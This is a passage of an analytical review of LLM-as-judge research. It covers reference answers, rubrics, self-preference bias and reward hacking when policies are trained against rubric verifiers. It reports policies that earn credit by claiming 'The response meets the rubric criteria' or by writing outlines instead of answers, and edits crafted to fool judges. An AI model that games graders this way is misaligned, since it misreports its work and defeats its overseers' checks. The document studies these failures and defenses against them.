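A reference made every judge more accurate on unaltered pairs, by 3.0 points on average and 4.74 for DeepSeek-V3. It made every judge less accurate on pairs edited to resemble the reference, by 1.5 points on average and 1.66 for DeepSeek-V3. The rubric raised accuracy by 1.0 points on average before the edits and lowered it by 1.0 after them. With about a thousand pairs, a change of a few tenths of a point for one judge could easily be due to chance. But the reference or rubric lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons on edited pairs, which is harder to attribute to chance, even though the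 judges graded the same pairs and chance may have affected their results in the same way.

Whether an aid is worth having therefore depends on how many responses exploit it. If it adds $g$ points on ordinary pairs and costs $l$ points on edited ones, it lowers overall accuracy only when the share of edited pairs exceeds

$$\frac{g}{g+l}$$

That share is about two-thirds for the reference and one-half for the rubric, based on the averages above. Few benchmarks will contain so many responses tailored to the grader, but a policy can learn to write them during training.

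The same formula gives only 11 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 with a reference, but that figure depends on how Li and colleagues counted ties. When they dropped the half-point tolerance, DeepSeek-R1 gained 5.7 points from the reference on unaltered pairs instead of 0.6, while GPT-4o-mini gained 0.6 instead of 3.1. The average gain hardly changed, at 3.2 points, so the combined results for all six judges are more trustworthy than those for any single judge.

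### How much of the damage came from the aid

Edits that imitated the reference lowered accuracy by an average of 12.8 points for judges that used the reference and 8.3 points for judges that never saw it. Seeing the reference can therefore account for only 4.5 of the 12.8 points. Edits aimed at the rubric lowered accuracy by 3.9 points with the rubric and 1.9 points without it.

The edits may have improved the weaker responses, which could explain the drop without an aid. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference answers, and most of the responses came from smaller models, so borrowing from the reference could have made a response clearer as well as more similar to it. GPT-4o-mini, which made the edits, may also have changed more than its instructions allowed. Li and colleagues do not report asking people whether the edited responses were still worse. If an edited response had become as good as the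 one it was compared with, a judge was right to raise its score.

The design also favours the judge that has no rubric or reference. Li and colleagues aimed every edit at the reference or the rubric, and none at the known weaknesses of holistic judging, such as a preference for longer responses. A fairer test would let the editor look for whatever raises the score under each method and then compare the resulting errors. Evidence from training has the same gap. In work by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, but no policy had been trained to score well with those judges.

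The choice of tasks probably makes the effects look larger than they would be elsewhere. Li and colleagues first tried the edits on 40 pairs from each of the 12 kinds of task and ranked the tasks by how much accuracy changed. They then took the most pairs from the tasks with the largest changes and only four pairs from each of the four least affected. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

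Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable. On edited pairs, each reasoning judge lost more accuracy from the aids than the ordinary judge from the same company. DeepSeek-R1 lost an average of 3.4 points across the two aids, compared with 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3. But every reasoning judge was more accurate than its counterpart on those pairs with either aid. In the swapped-reference experiment, reasoning models followed a false reference more closely than ordinary models did. Close attention to the reference would help a judge in that experiment but mislead it on edited pairs, where a worse response has taken on the reference's features.

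### Five biases and their success rates

Li and colleagues name five ways in which an aid can mislead a judge:

- Format bias: the judge favours a response that shares the structure or phrasing of the reference.
- Solution fixation: the judge favours responses that share the reference's method or content.
- Stereotype amplification: background material, such as a character profile, leads the judge to reward behaviour that fits a stereotype but not the scene.
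- Criteria loopholes: the judge overlooks faults that the rubric doesn't mention, so a response can gain by appealing to what it does mention.
- Criteria entanglement: a strength on one criterion raises the marks on others.

To measure these biases, the researchers built a harder set of 400 single responses, made up of solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, stories, and dialogues in which models play characters from novels. DeepSeek-R1 edited the responses, using a separate type of edit for each bias. An edit to a mathematics solution succeeded if the judge had correctly located the error before the edit but failed to do so afterward. An edit to a story or dialogue succeeded if the score rose by a set amount (half a point for stories). The table gives the success rates for stories. Its first column shows how often unaltered stories met the same test, which presumably happened because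 the judge's scores vary between runs.

| Judge (stories) | Unaltered | Format | Solution fixation | Criteria loopholes | Criteria entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 12% | 19% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 19% | 45% | 27% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 20% | 44% | 15% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 28% | 52% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 22% | 53% | 18% | 34% |

Solution fixation had the largest effect on stories. It also had a strong effect in mathematics, with success rates of 47 per cent for QwQ-32B and 36 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and in role-playing, with rates of 45 and 43 per cent respectively. The two models' rates for unaltered responses were between 8 and 15 per cent.

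Some of these successes may not be errors. One story's revision turned a nameless traveller sheltering in a design studio into a troubled woman carrying a blank journal, and QwQ-32B raised the story's score from 5.19 to 6.81. Li and colleagues argue that the additions spoil the story's subtlety, but another reader might prefer the more definite character. In role-playing, the rubric requires the judge to deduct marks when characters react differently from those in the original dialogue, so a judge that rewards events copied from that dialogue is partly following its instructions.

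Format bias was strongest in mathematics. Rewriting a faulty solution in the style of the official one succeeded 27 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 per cent for unaltered solutions. GPT-4o-mini had the largest increase, from 8 to 55 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that judges treat formulaic phrases such as "therefore" as signs of quality. But a rewrite would also count as a success if it had accidentally repaired the error or moved it to another step.

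The evidence for stereotype amplification is weak. Its success rates of 7 to 20 per cent were only 2 to 7 percentage points above those for unaltered dialogues, though Li and colleagues describe it as strong. They tested it only in role-playing.

The success of criteria loopholes depended on the kind of rubric. In role-playing, where judges deduct points for specific faults, edits aimed at the rubric worked no better than chance variation on the three ordinary judges but roughly doubled the rate for the two reasoning judges. The story rubrics ask for broader judgments, which may leave more room for superficial appeals.

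Criteria entanglement is harder to assess. In the role-playing version, the edit improves the dialogue's flow and consistency without changing its other qualities, so the total should rise somewhat. The success rule does not separate that deserved increase from undeserved increases on the other criteria.

Li and colleagues give no success rates for judges without a reference or rubric on this harder set. The rates they do report show that the edits changed verdicts, but only the paired comparison suggests how much the reference or rubric was responsible.

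### Errors planted in good answers

An earlier study, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), tested the opposite kind of edit, one that makes a good response worse. The researchers altered GPT-4-turbo's answers to 500 prompts to produce 2,400 new versions. Of these, 1,884 contained a planted fault, such as a misspelling, a wrong name or number, a missing fact, a calculation error or an ignored instruction. The other 516 had changes that should not affect the score. Graduate students checked that each fault deserved a lower mark.

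Five judge models, all now old, graded the answers with several kinds of prompt. Some prompts gave only the question and answer, while others added a rubric, a quality to focus on, or both. Other prompts asked the judge to compare two answers or gave it a reference answer. On average, the judges missed more than half of the faults. Adding a rubric did not make them reliable, but prompts with a reference answer worked comparatively well. Sometimes a judge described the fault in its explanation and still gave the same score.

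This result is compatible with ComplexEval's. Comparing an answer with a good reference helps to expose a planted error because the error makes the two differ. In ComplexEval, the edits made a worse response resemble the reference, so the comparison helped to hide its faults. Doddapaneni and colleagues' test may also have been unusually easy for a judge with a reference. If the reference was the original answer, as their design suggests, the two texts differed only in the planted error. The test would then show little about judging a correct answer that takes another approach.

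### One rubric or many separate criteria

For ordinary responses, the choice is often between kinds of rubric. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from RAND, compares five ways of using a rubric on school essays, two sets of biology answers and responses to harmful requests, all marked by experts. The simplest method gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one score. Criteria decomposition breaks the rubric into smaller criteria and combines the results. The other three methods present the rubric as a list of items, have a language model rewrite it, or use software to optimise the prompt.

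The single rubric did best, reducing the average distance from the experts' marks by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline graders. Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods. A list of items may help small models or tasks with long lists of criteria, but Dev and colleagues found no consistent advantage. In several cases the single-rubric grader was at least as accurate as people without specialist training, at less than a thousandth of the cost, though the comparison with people was a small pilot.

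All five methods use a rubric, so the study does not show what a rubric adds. The baselines are other automated graders, including Prometheus (an older model trained for judging) and the small GPT-4.1 nano. Part of the improvement could therefore come from using a better judge.

The poor results for decomposition may not contradict the usual advice to judge each criterion separately, because the RAND study derived its separate criteria from rubrics that experts had applied as a whole. An error in splitting a rubric or weighting its parts would move the total away from the experts' marks, even if the judge assessed every criterion correctly. HealthBench avoids splitting errors because physicians wrote its criteria as separate items.

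*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) comes closer to testing judges with and without a rubric. It tests five open models with two prompts on the same essays. The short prompt named only the scale and any qualities to mark (traits), such as grammar, while the long one added the full rubric with a description of each level. The essays come from three collections. ASAP 2.0 has a single overall mark for each of its 24,728 essays, and the other two have separate marks for several traits. The table shows agreement with human marks as quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

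| Judge | Overall mark, short prompt | Overall mark, full rubric | Six traits (ELLIPSE), short prompt | Six traits, full rubric | Three traits (DREsS), short prompt | Three traits, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | 0.321 | 0.235 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 | 0.463 | 0.184 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.216 |
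| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 | 0.299 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.100 |

For the overall mark, the short prompt amounts to holistic grading, and every judge did better with the full rubric. Llama 3.1 70B matched the human readers' mark exactly on 17.4 per cent of the essays without the rubric and 47.1 per cent with it. Much of this improvement came from grading less strictly, as its marks averaged 0.39 below the human ones without the rubric and only 0.05 below with it.

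For traits, the full rubric often made agreement worse. On DREsS, agreement fell for all five judges, while on ELLIPSE it fell for two, rose for two and stayed the same for one. Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better for traits, but their ELLIPSE results support this only for some models. They suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another, but they did not test this.

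Agreement was higher for overall marks than for traits, but the essays came from different collections, with different writers, markers and scales, so this does not show that holistic grading is more accurate. Many of the trait errors were consistent. On ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar about a point lower than people did on a scale from 1 to 5, with either prompt. Kucia and colleagues could detect that bias with as few as five essays marked by people, so a developer could easily correct for it. But changing every mark by the same amount would not fix mistakes about which essays are better.

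The study also provides evidence on whether automated graders reward length, as has long been suspected. On ASAP 2.0, word count correlated more strongly with the human marks (0.71) than with those of Llama 3.1 70B (0.47). On ELLIPSE, length correlated more strongly with the model's marks (0.33) than with the human marks (0.18). These correlations do not show how much the graders rewarded length itself.

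### Criteria judged together

Testing whether criteria interfere with each other requires keeping the response and the criterion fixed while changing the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) does this by having the judge assess each criterion in a separate request and then up to ten of them in one request. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7 per cent of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36 per cent of responses.

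The two figures are consistent if changes can affect any criterion. If each of nine criteria independently keeps its verdict with probability 0.887, all nine would stay the same $0.887^9$, or 34 per cent, of the time. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain this many changes, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98 per cent of the time when they repeated the task. At 98 per cent, all nine verdicts would match 83 per cent of the time.

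Longer lists made the problem worse. On research questions marked from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's marks moved by an average of 0.20 when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 when it judged eight. Reordering the list or adding criteria from unrelated questions also changed some verdicts. In one example, a smaller Qwen model gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when that was the only criterion. When it judged three criteria together, it criticized the same missing citation more harshly and gave 2.

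Judging criteria together can change a verdict without making it worse. It lowered agreement with GPT-4.1's HealthBench verdicts from 83.0 to 81.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but raised it from 72.9 to 77.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 70.2 to 72.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Related criteria may give a weak judge useful context. GPT-4.1 is also a model judge and can be wrong, so these figures do not establish which method is more accurate.

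To fix this, the researchers trained judges to write the same analysis of a criterion in a list as they would if they saw it alone. On the research questions, the share of responses for which Qwen3-8B's verdicts all matched rose from 22 to 59 per cent. On HealthBench, however, the same training lowered that model's agreement with GPT-4.1 on criteria judged together from 77.3 to 73.1 per cent, because it moved those verdicts closer to the ones the model gave one at a time, which had agreed less with GPT-4.1 before the training.

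Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in role-playing dialogues with up to 20 known faults. Judges that assessed all the qualities together never found more than about 15 faults. Judges that assessed one quality at a time were not limited in this way, but they reported one or two faults even when there were none. Using a separate request for each quality may therefore reduce missed faults but add some false alarms.

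### Judges marking their own responses against a rubric

A precise criterion might seem to leave a judge little room to favour its own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 models that served as both writers and judges. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains no commas or whether code passes a test. For each judge, they calculated

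$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{false positive rate on its own responses}}{\text{average false positive rate on unrelated models' responses}}$$

A judge that is lenient with every model has a ratio of about 1. The comparison leaves out other models from the judge's own family, which the judge may also favour.

On IFEval, a test of instruction following, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. The ratios were often larger on programming problems. GPT-5's was 20, although it was the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. It passed faulty code from unrelated models so rarely that a modest error rate on its own code could produce a very high ratio. Its code might also contain subtler mistakes that any judge would find harder to catch. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared problems of similar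 difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands.

On HealthBench, six judges had ratios above 1, while five were harder on their own responses. After allowing for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave its own responses 4.6 points out of 100 more than a majority vote of five other models did, which could change the order of closely matched models. But no physician marked these responses, so some of GPT-5's higher marks may have been correct. Criteria describing faults were more prone to self-preference than criteria describing strengths, and criteria about communication or emergency referrals were more prone to it than those about accuracy.

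Pombal and colleagues also compared ways of judging on IFEval. Self-preference was about the same whether a judge marked criteria or gave one response a single score, but much stronger when it chose between two responses. It was slightly weaker when the judge saw all the criteria together than when it saw them one at a time. Every judge saw the criteria in some form, so this comparison measures the effect of the type of verdict, not of having a rubric. A majority vote among judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

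Self-preference could also explain some of the accuracy that ComplexEval's judges lost even when they saw no rubric or reference answer. GPT-4o-mini had edited the weaker responses to resemble text by DeepSeek-V3, and these two models lost the most accuracy on those pairs when judging without the reference. GPT-4o-mini lost 10.8 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 9.5, while the other OpenAI judge lost 8.7, the other DeepSeek judge 8.0, and the two Qwen judges 6.2 and 6.5. GPT-4o-mini also lost the most, 3.9 points, on the pairs it had edited to appeal to the rubric. Six judges are too few to establish the cause, and Li and colleagues did not test for self-preference. Repeating the experiment with references and edits from a model unrelated to any of the judges would show whether the pattern holds.

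## Training against a rubric: criteria credited but not met

Developers accepted the risk of reward hacking because rubric rewards improved their models. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues trained models with rubrics on medical and science questions, and Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues trained models with a checklist for each instruction. Both groups reported gains, and the second titled its paper *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. (A reward model is trained to give each response one overall score.) Mahmoud and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5-7B against medical rubrics and raised its HealthBench score from 0.214 to as much as 0.319, without using HealthBench's own grader in training. They also measured how much of the new credit was mistaken.

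### One policy and two training verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. For each subject, one run used a weak training verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), with otherwise identical settings.

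The judge panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1 per cent of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9 per cent in medicine but only 75.8 per cent in science. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is one reason developers still use verifiers of this quality.

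The panel graded the same responses as the training verifier, using the same rubrics and instructions, so any gap between the two rewards comes from the choice of judge.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the policy's responses to the same 300 test prompts. They counted a criterion as newly credited if the training verifier passed it at that checkpoint but had failed it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

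$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over all criteria for all prompts. An invented example with four criteria shows what the rate counts.

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier at last checkpoint | Verifier now | Panel judges who accept it now |
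|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| B | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| C | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| D | 6 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

Criteria A, B and C are newly credited and have a total weight of 12. Only B, with a weight of 4, counts as exploitation, so the rate is 4/12, or 33 per cent. C does not count because one panel judge accepts it. The verifier is also wrong about D by the panel's standard, but D does not count because the verifier had already credited it.

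With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

The starting rate of 39 per cent is consistent with the verifier's false positives making up only 10.3 per cent of medical criteria, because the untrained policy met few criteria. It earned only about a quarter of the available medical reward from the panel. If a response meets 25 of 100 criteria, and the verifier misses 7 of those and wrongly passes 10 others, it credits 28 criteria, of which about 36 per cent were not met.

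The rise is harder to interpret. Suppose that early in training the policy gains credit for 60 criteria that it meets and 40 that it doesn't. If it later gains credit for only 20 more that it meets and another 40 that it doesn't, the exploitation rate rises from 40 to 67 per cent, although the policy is no better at fooling the verifier. A rising rate may therefore simply reflect fewer real improvements.

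The rewards themselves are clearer evidence. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising to the end or very near it. The panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 350 and then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. HealthBench scores followed a similar course:

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
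| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak verifier lost about a fifth of its gain by these figures, though the paper puts the loss at a quarter. This decline doesn't depend on the panel or on machine-written criteria, since physicians wrote HealthBench's. The policy still finished well above where it started on these rubric-based measures, although judges working without a rubric viewed it less favourably.

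Mahmoud and colleagues had enough computing power for only one training run per setting, so chance may explain some of the difference between the verifiers. But the pattern appeared in both subjects, and again when they repeated the weak-verifier medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

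### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate treats a unanimous rejection as correct. To test this assumption, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with experts who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak verifier) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong verifier) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
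| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this measure, the strong verifier was about as accurate as the panel. When the verifier passed a criterion that the panel rejected, the panel was not clearly right, so some of the 15 to 28 per cent of credit counted as incorrect in the strong-verifier runs may have been deserved. The weak verifier was only about 4 to 6 points less accurate than the panel.

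The researchers call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they do not count a criterion as exploited if even one panel judge dissents. The rates would be lower bounds only if the panel's unanimous rejections were reliable. In addition, the experts marked responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo under other rubrics, so their marks do not show how well the panel judges responses from a policy trained to score well with a verifier.

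### Three ways to credit an unmet criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training verifier had wrongly given credit. The researchers grouped these sentences into three main types, and a smaller model sorted the cases into them.

One criterion in the medical rubrics requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. None of the invented responses in the table meets this criterion, but a grader could credit each one because of a different type of error.

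| Type of error | Share of cases | Response that might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy because the blood is thinner." |
| A related point counts as the precise one | 29.4% | "A pregnant woman's body makes much more blood." |

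The first response leaves out the dilution. In most errors of this type, the response omitted a condition, as here, and in a few it listed too few items. The verifier made these errors despite instructions to pass a criterion only if the response met every part.

The second response doesn't compare plasma with red cells, so the verifier has to supply the comparison itself. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it credited medical students with diagnoses they had not written. This type also includes responses that make the main claim but omit a required reason or qualification.

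The third type is closest to keyword matching. In most of these cases, which made up 21.1 per cent of the total, the verifier accepted a response because it was on the right topic. The relevance judges made much the same error when they rated a passage too highly because it contained the search query.

As a verifier, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of basic limits in rubric verification. The similarity may also come partly from the method, because both verifiers used the same rubrics and the same two models described and sorted all the errors.

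### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how far the policy has learned to write the same kind of response without seeing a rubric as it would with one.

For this test, the researchers add the rubric to the prompt and have the policy write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric in front of it. For a question $x$ with rubric $C$ and a response $o$ of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), the gap is

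$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\Big]$$

averaged over all the responses, where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the response. If every token had a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap would be $\log 0.4 - \log 0.5$, or −0.22. A gap of zero would mean that the rubric made no difference to how the policy wrote.

A closing gap is a good sign only if the responses written with the rubric are good, and the panel rated them highly. Even the untrained model earned 0.75 of the available reward when given the medical rubrics, compared with 0.25 without them. In the weak-verifier medical run, the policy never earned more than 0.38 without the rubric. The responses written with rubrics also kept their quality during training, so a decline in their quality does not explain why the gap closed.

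With the weak verifiers, the gap narrowed until about the middle of training and then levelled off or widened again, whereas with the strong ones it kept narrowing to the end. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak verifiers' own reward did not show when to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 between the gap and the panel's reward within each run. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves that rise early and then flatten will be highly correlated. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, although it comes from only six runs across the main experiments and the two larger policies.

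The gap shows that a policy has stopped improving, but it does not distinguish a policy that has learned all it could from one that has started exploiting the verifier. The benefit of stopping on time was also modest. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given a panel reward at most 0.13 per cent below the best checkpoint's, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent below for stopping at the highest training reward.

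### Responses that claim to meet the rubric

A policy can also earn credit by saying that it has met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (October 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model before rubric training. In both, a larger teacher model could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model learned to imitate complete responses the teacher had written to maximise the rubric score. In on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own responses and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Reinforcement learning followed, with Qwen3-32B as the training verifier.

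On science questions, the fine-tuned policy increasingly described its answers instead of giving them. When asked to derive a probability distribution in physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The verifier gave this response full marks, but gave 0.648 to a response from the distilled policy that contained actual formulas.

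The researchers used keywords and phrases to flag responses that referred to the rubric or praised their own correctness. The same verifier then graded the flagged responses again, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer. The table shows the results after 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

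| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

For the fine-tuned policy, the new instructions alone lowered the average to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it further to 0.404. Qwen3-32B could therefore reject most of the empty claims once told to look for them. It received the warning and the request for quotations together, so the experiment does not show which helped more.

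Because unflagged responses kept their original scores, the distilled policy's small loss mainly shows that the keyword search flagged few of its responses, not that they all passed a stricter check. In a separate comparison on held-out science questions, GPT-4o-mini applied a similar check to every response. The 7-billion-parameter policies scored 0.815 after fine-tuning and 0.829 after distillation, a much smaller difference. The two comparisons used different judges and possibly different checkpoints.

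Inflated scores also made the reward less useful for training. After 600 steps, the verifier gave full marks to all eight of the fine-tuned policy's responses for 41.2 per cent of the prompts, so the policy had no differences in rubric score to learn from on those prompts.

The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned policy learned to make such claims from the teacher, which was told to maximise the score. But when they removed that instruction, the policy began writing directions for an answer without carrying them out. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote lines such as "Provide a quantitative example" but gave no example, and the verifier gave the outline 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such directions flagged 42.6 per cent of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search can also flag sound practical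 advice, so not every flagged response was an evasion.

The outlines resemble the keyword lists that worked at Edgenuity because they name the expected content without stating it. A judge that has to quote evidence should catch them more often. But the researchers used the stricter prompt only to grade finished responses, so it is unknown whether a policy trained against it would answer properly or learn to exploit something else.

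### Changing which criteria count

Generic criteria are especially easy to exploit. If many rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, a policy can earn those points by opening every response with the same tidy list. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step to make this kind of habit a less reliable way to earn points. All 16 responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

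On average, dropout does not make a shortcut less rewarding relative to a broader advantage. Suppose two responses each score 10 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads shrink to 5 points on average. But the first response's lead is either 10 points or nothing at each step, a standard deviation of 5, while the standard deviation for the second is only about 1.6. Dropout thus makes the reward for the narrow advantage noisier, so the policy may learn it more slowly. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

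Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' responses to questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses kept rising, to 72 per cent. In science, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

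The researchers point out that a judge with a fixed bias would shift its whole curve but could not make one curve fall while the other rose. However, a judge whose errors changed with the policy's style could cause this. Late in training, the responses without dropout had filled with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that the decline was real.

The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent.

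| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the score in all six science comparisons, by 2 to 7 points. The medical gains were smaller, and the largest of them may be due to chance. Nearly every setting had only one training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. The first run averaged 26.2, and the second averaged 23.1, just below the score without dropout.

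Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria lowered the largest model's medical score to 27.7. Another method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's responses to a prompt differ, lowered it to 27.0.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the largest model's scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks. Its peak without dropout was 67.5, well above its average late in training with dropout. A developer who can occasionally check scores with a stronger judge might therefore gain more by stopping near the peak than by using dropout.

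GPT-4o-mini also continued to pass most of the criteria that the stronger judge rejected. After 600 steps without dropout, it passed about 80 per cent of them in both subjects. With half the criteria dropped, it still passed 79 per cent in medicine and 74 per cent in science. The main improvement was that the policy's responses met more criteria according to the stronger judge.

Repetition within a rubric weakens the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. The researchers therefore tried block dropout, which drops criteria with similar wording as a group. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons they report. The largest gain came from the medical policy with repeat runs, but in the earlier pair of runs for that policy, block dropout scored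 1.1 points lower.

### Verifying criteria in long reports and coding sessions

Developers now also use rubrics to grade AI agents, whose work can be far longer than an answer to a question. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for records of coding sessions. The reports average about 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400. Two groups of people independently marked every criterion and agreed on 90.4 per cent. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

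The table shows balanced accuracy for the best judge on each task, the strong verifier from Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a smaller version of that verifier, and a weak model.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

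The best judges did about as well as the human annotators, who averaged 94.5 per cent on reports and 90.5 per cent on coding sessions. GPT-OSS-120B was much less reliable on coding, so a verifier adequate for medical answers may be a poor choice for training coding agents.

These figures probably make the judges look more reliable than they are. Peng and colleagues excluded criteria that combine several independent conditions, but such criteria, when only partly met, were the most common source of error in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. The reports and coding sessions also came from ordinary models that had not been trained to satisfy the judges.

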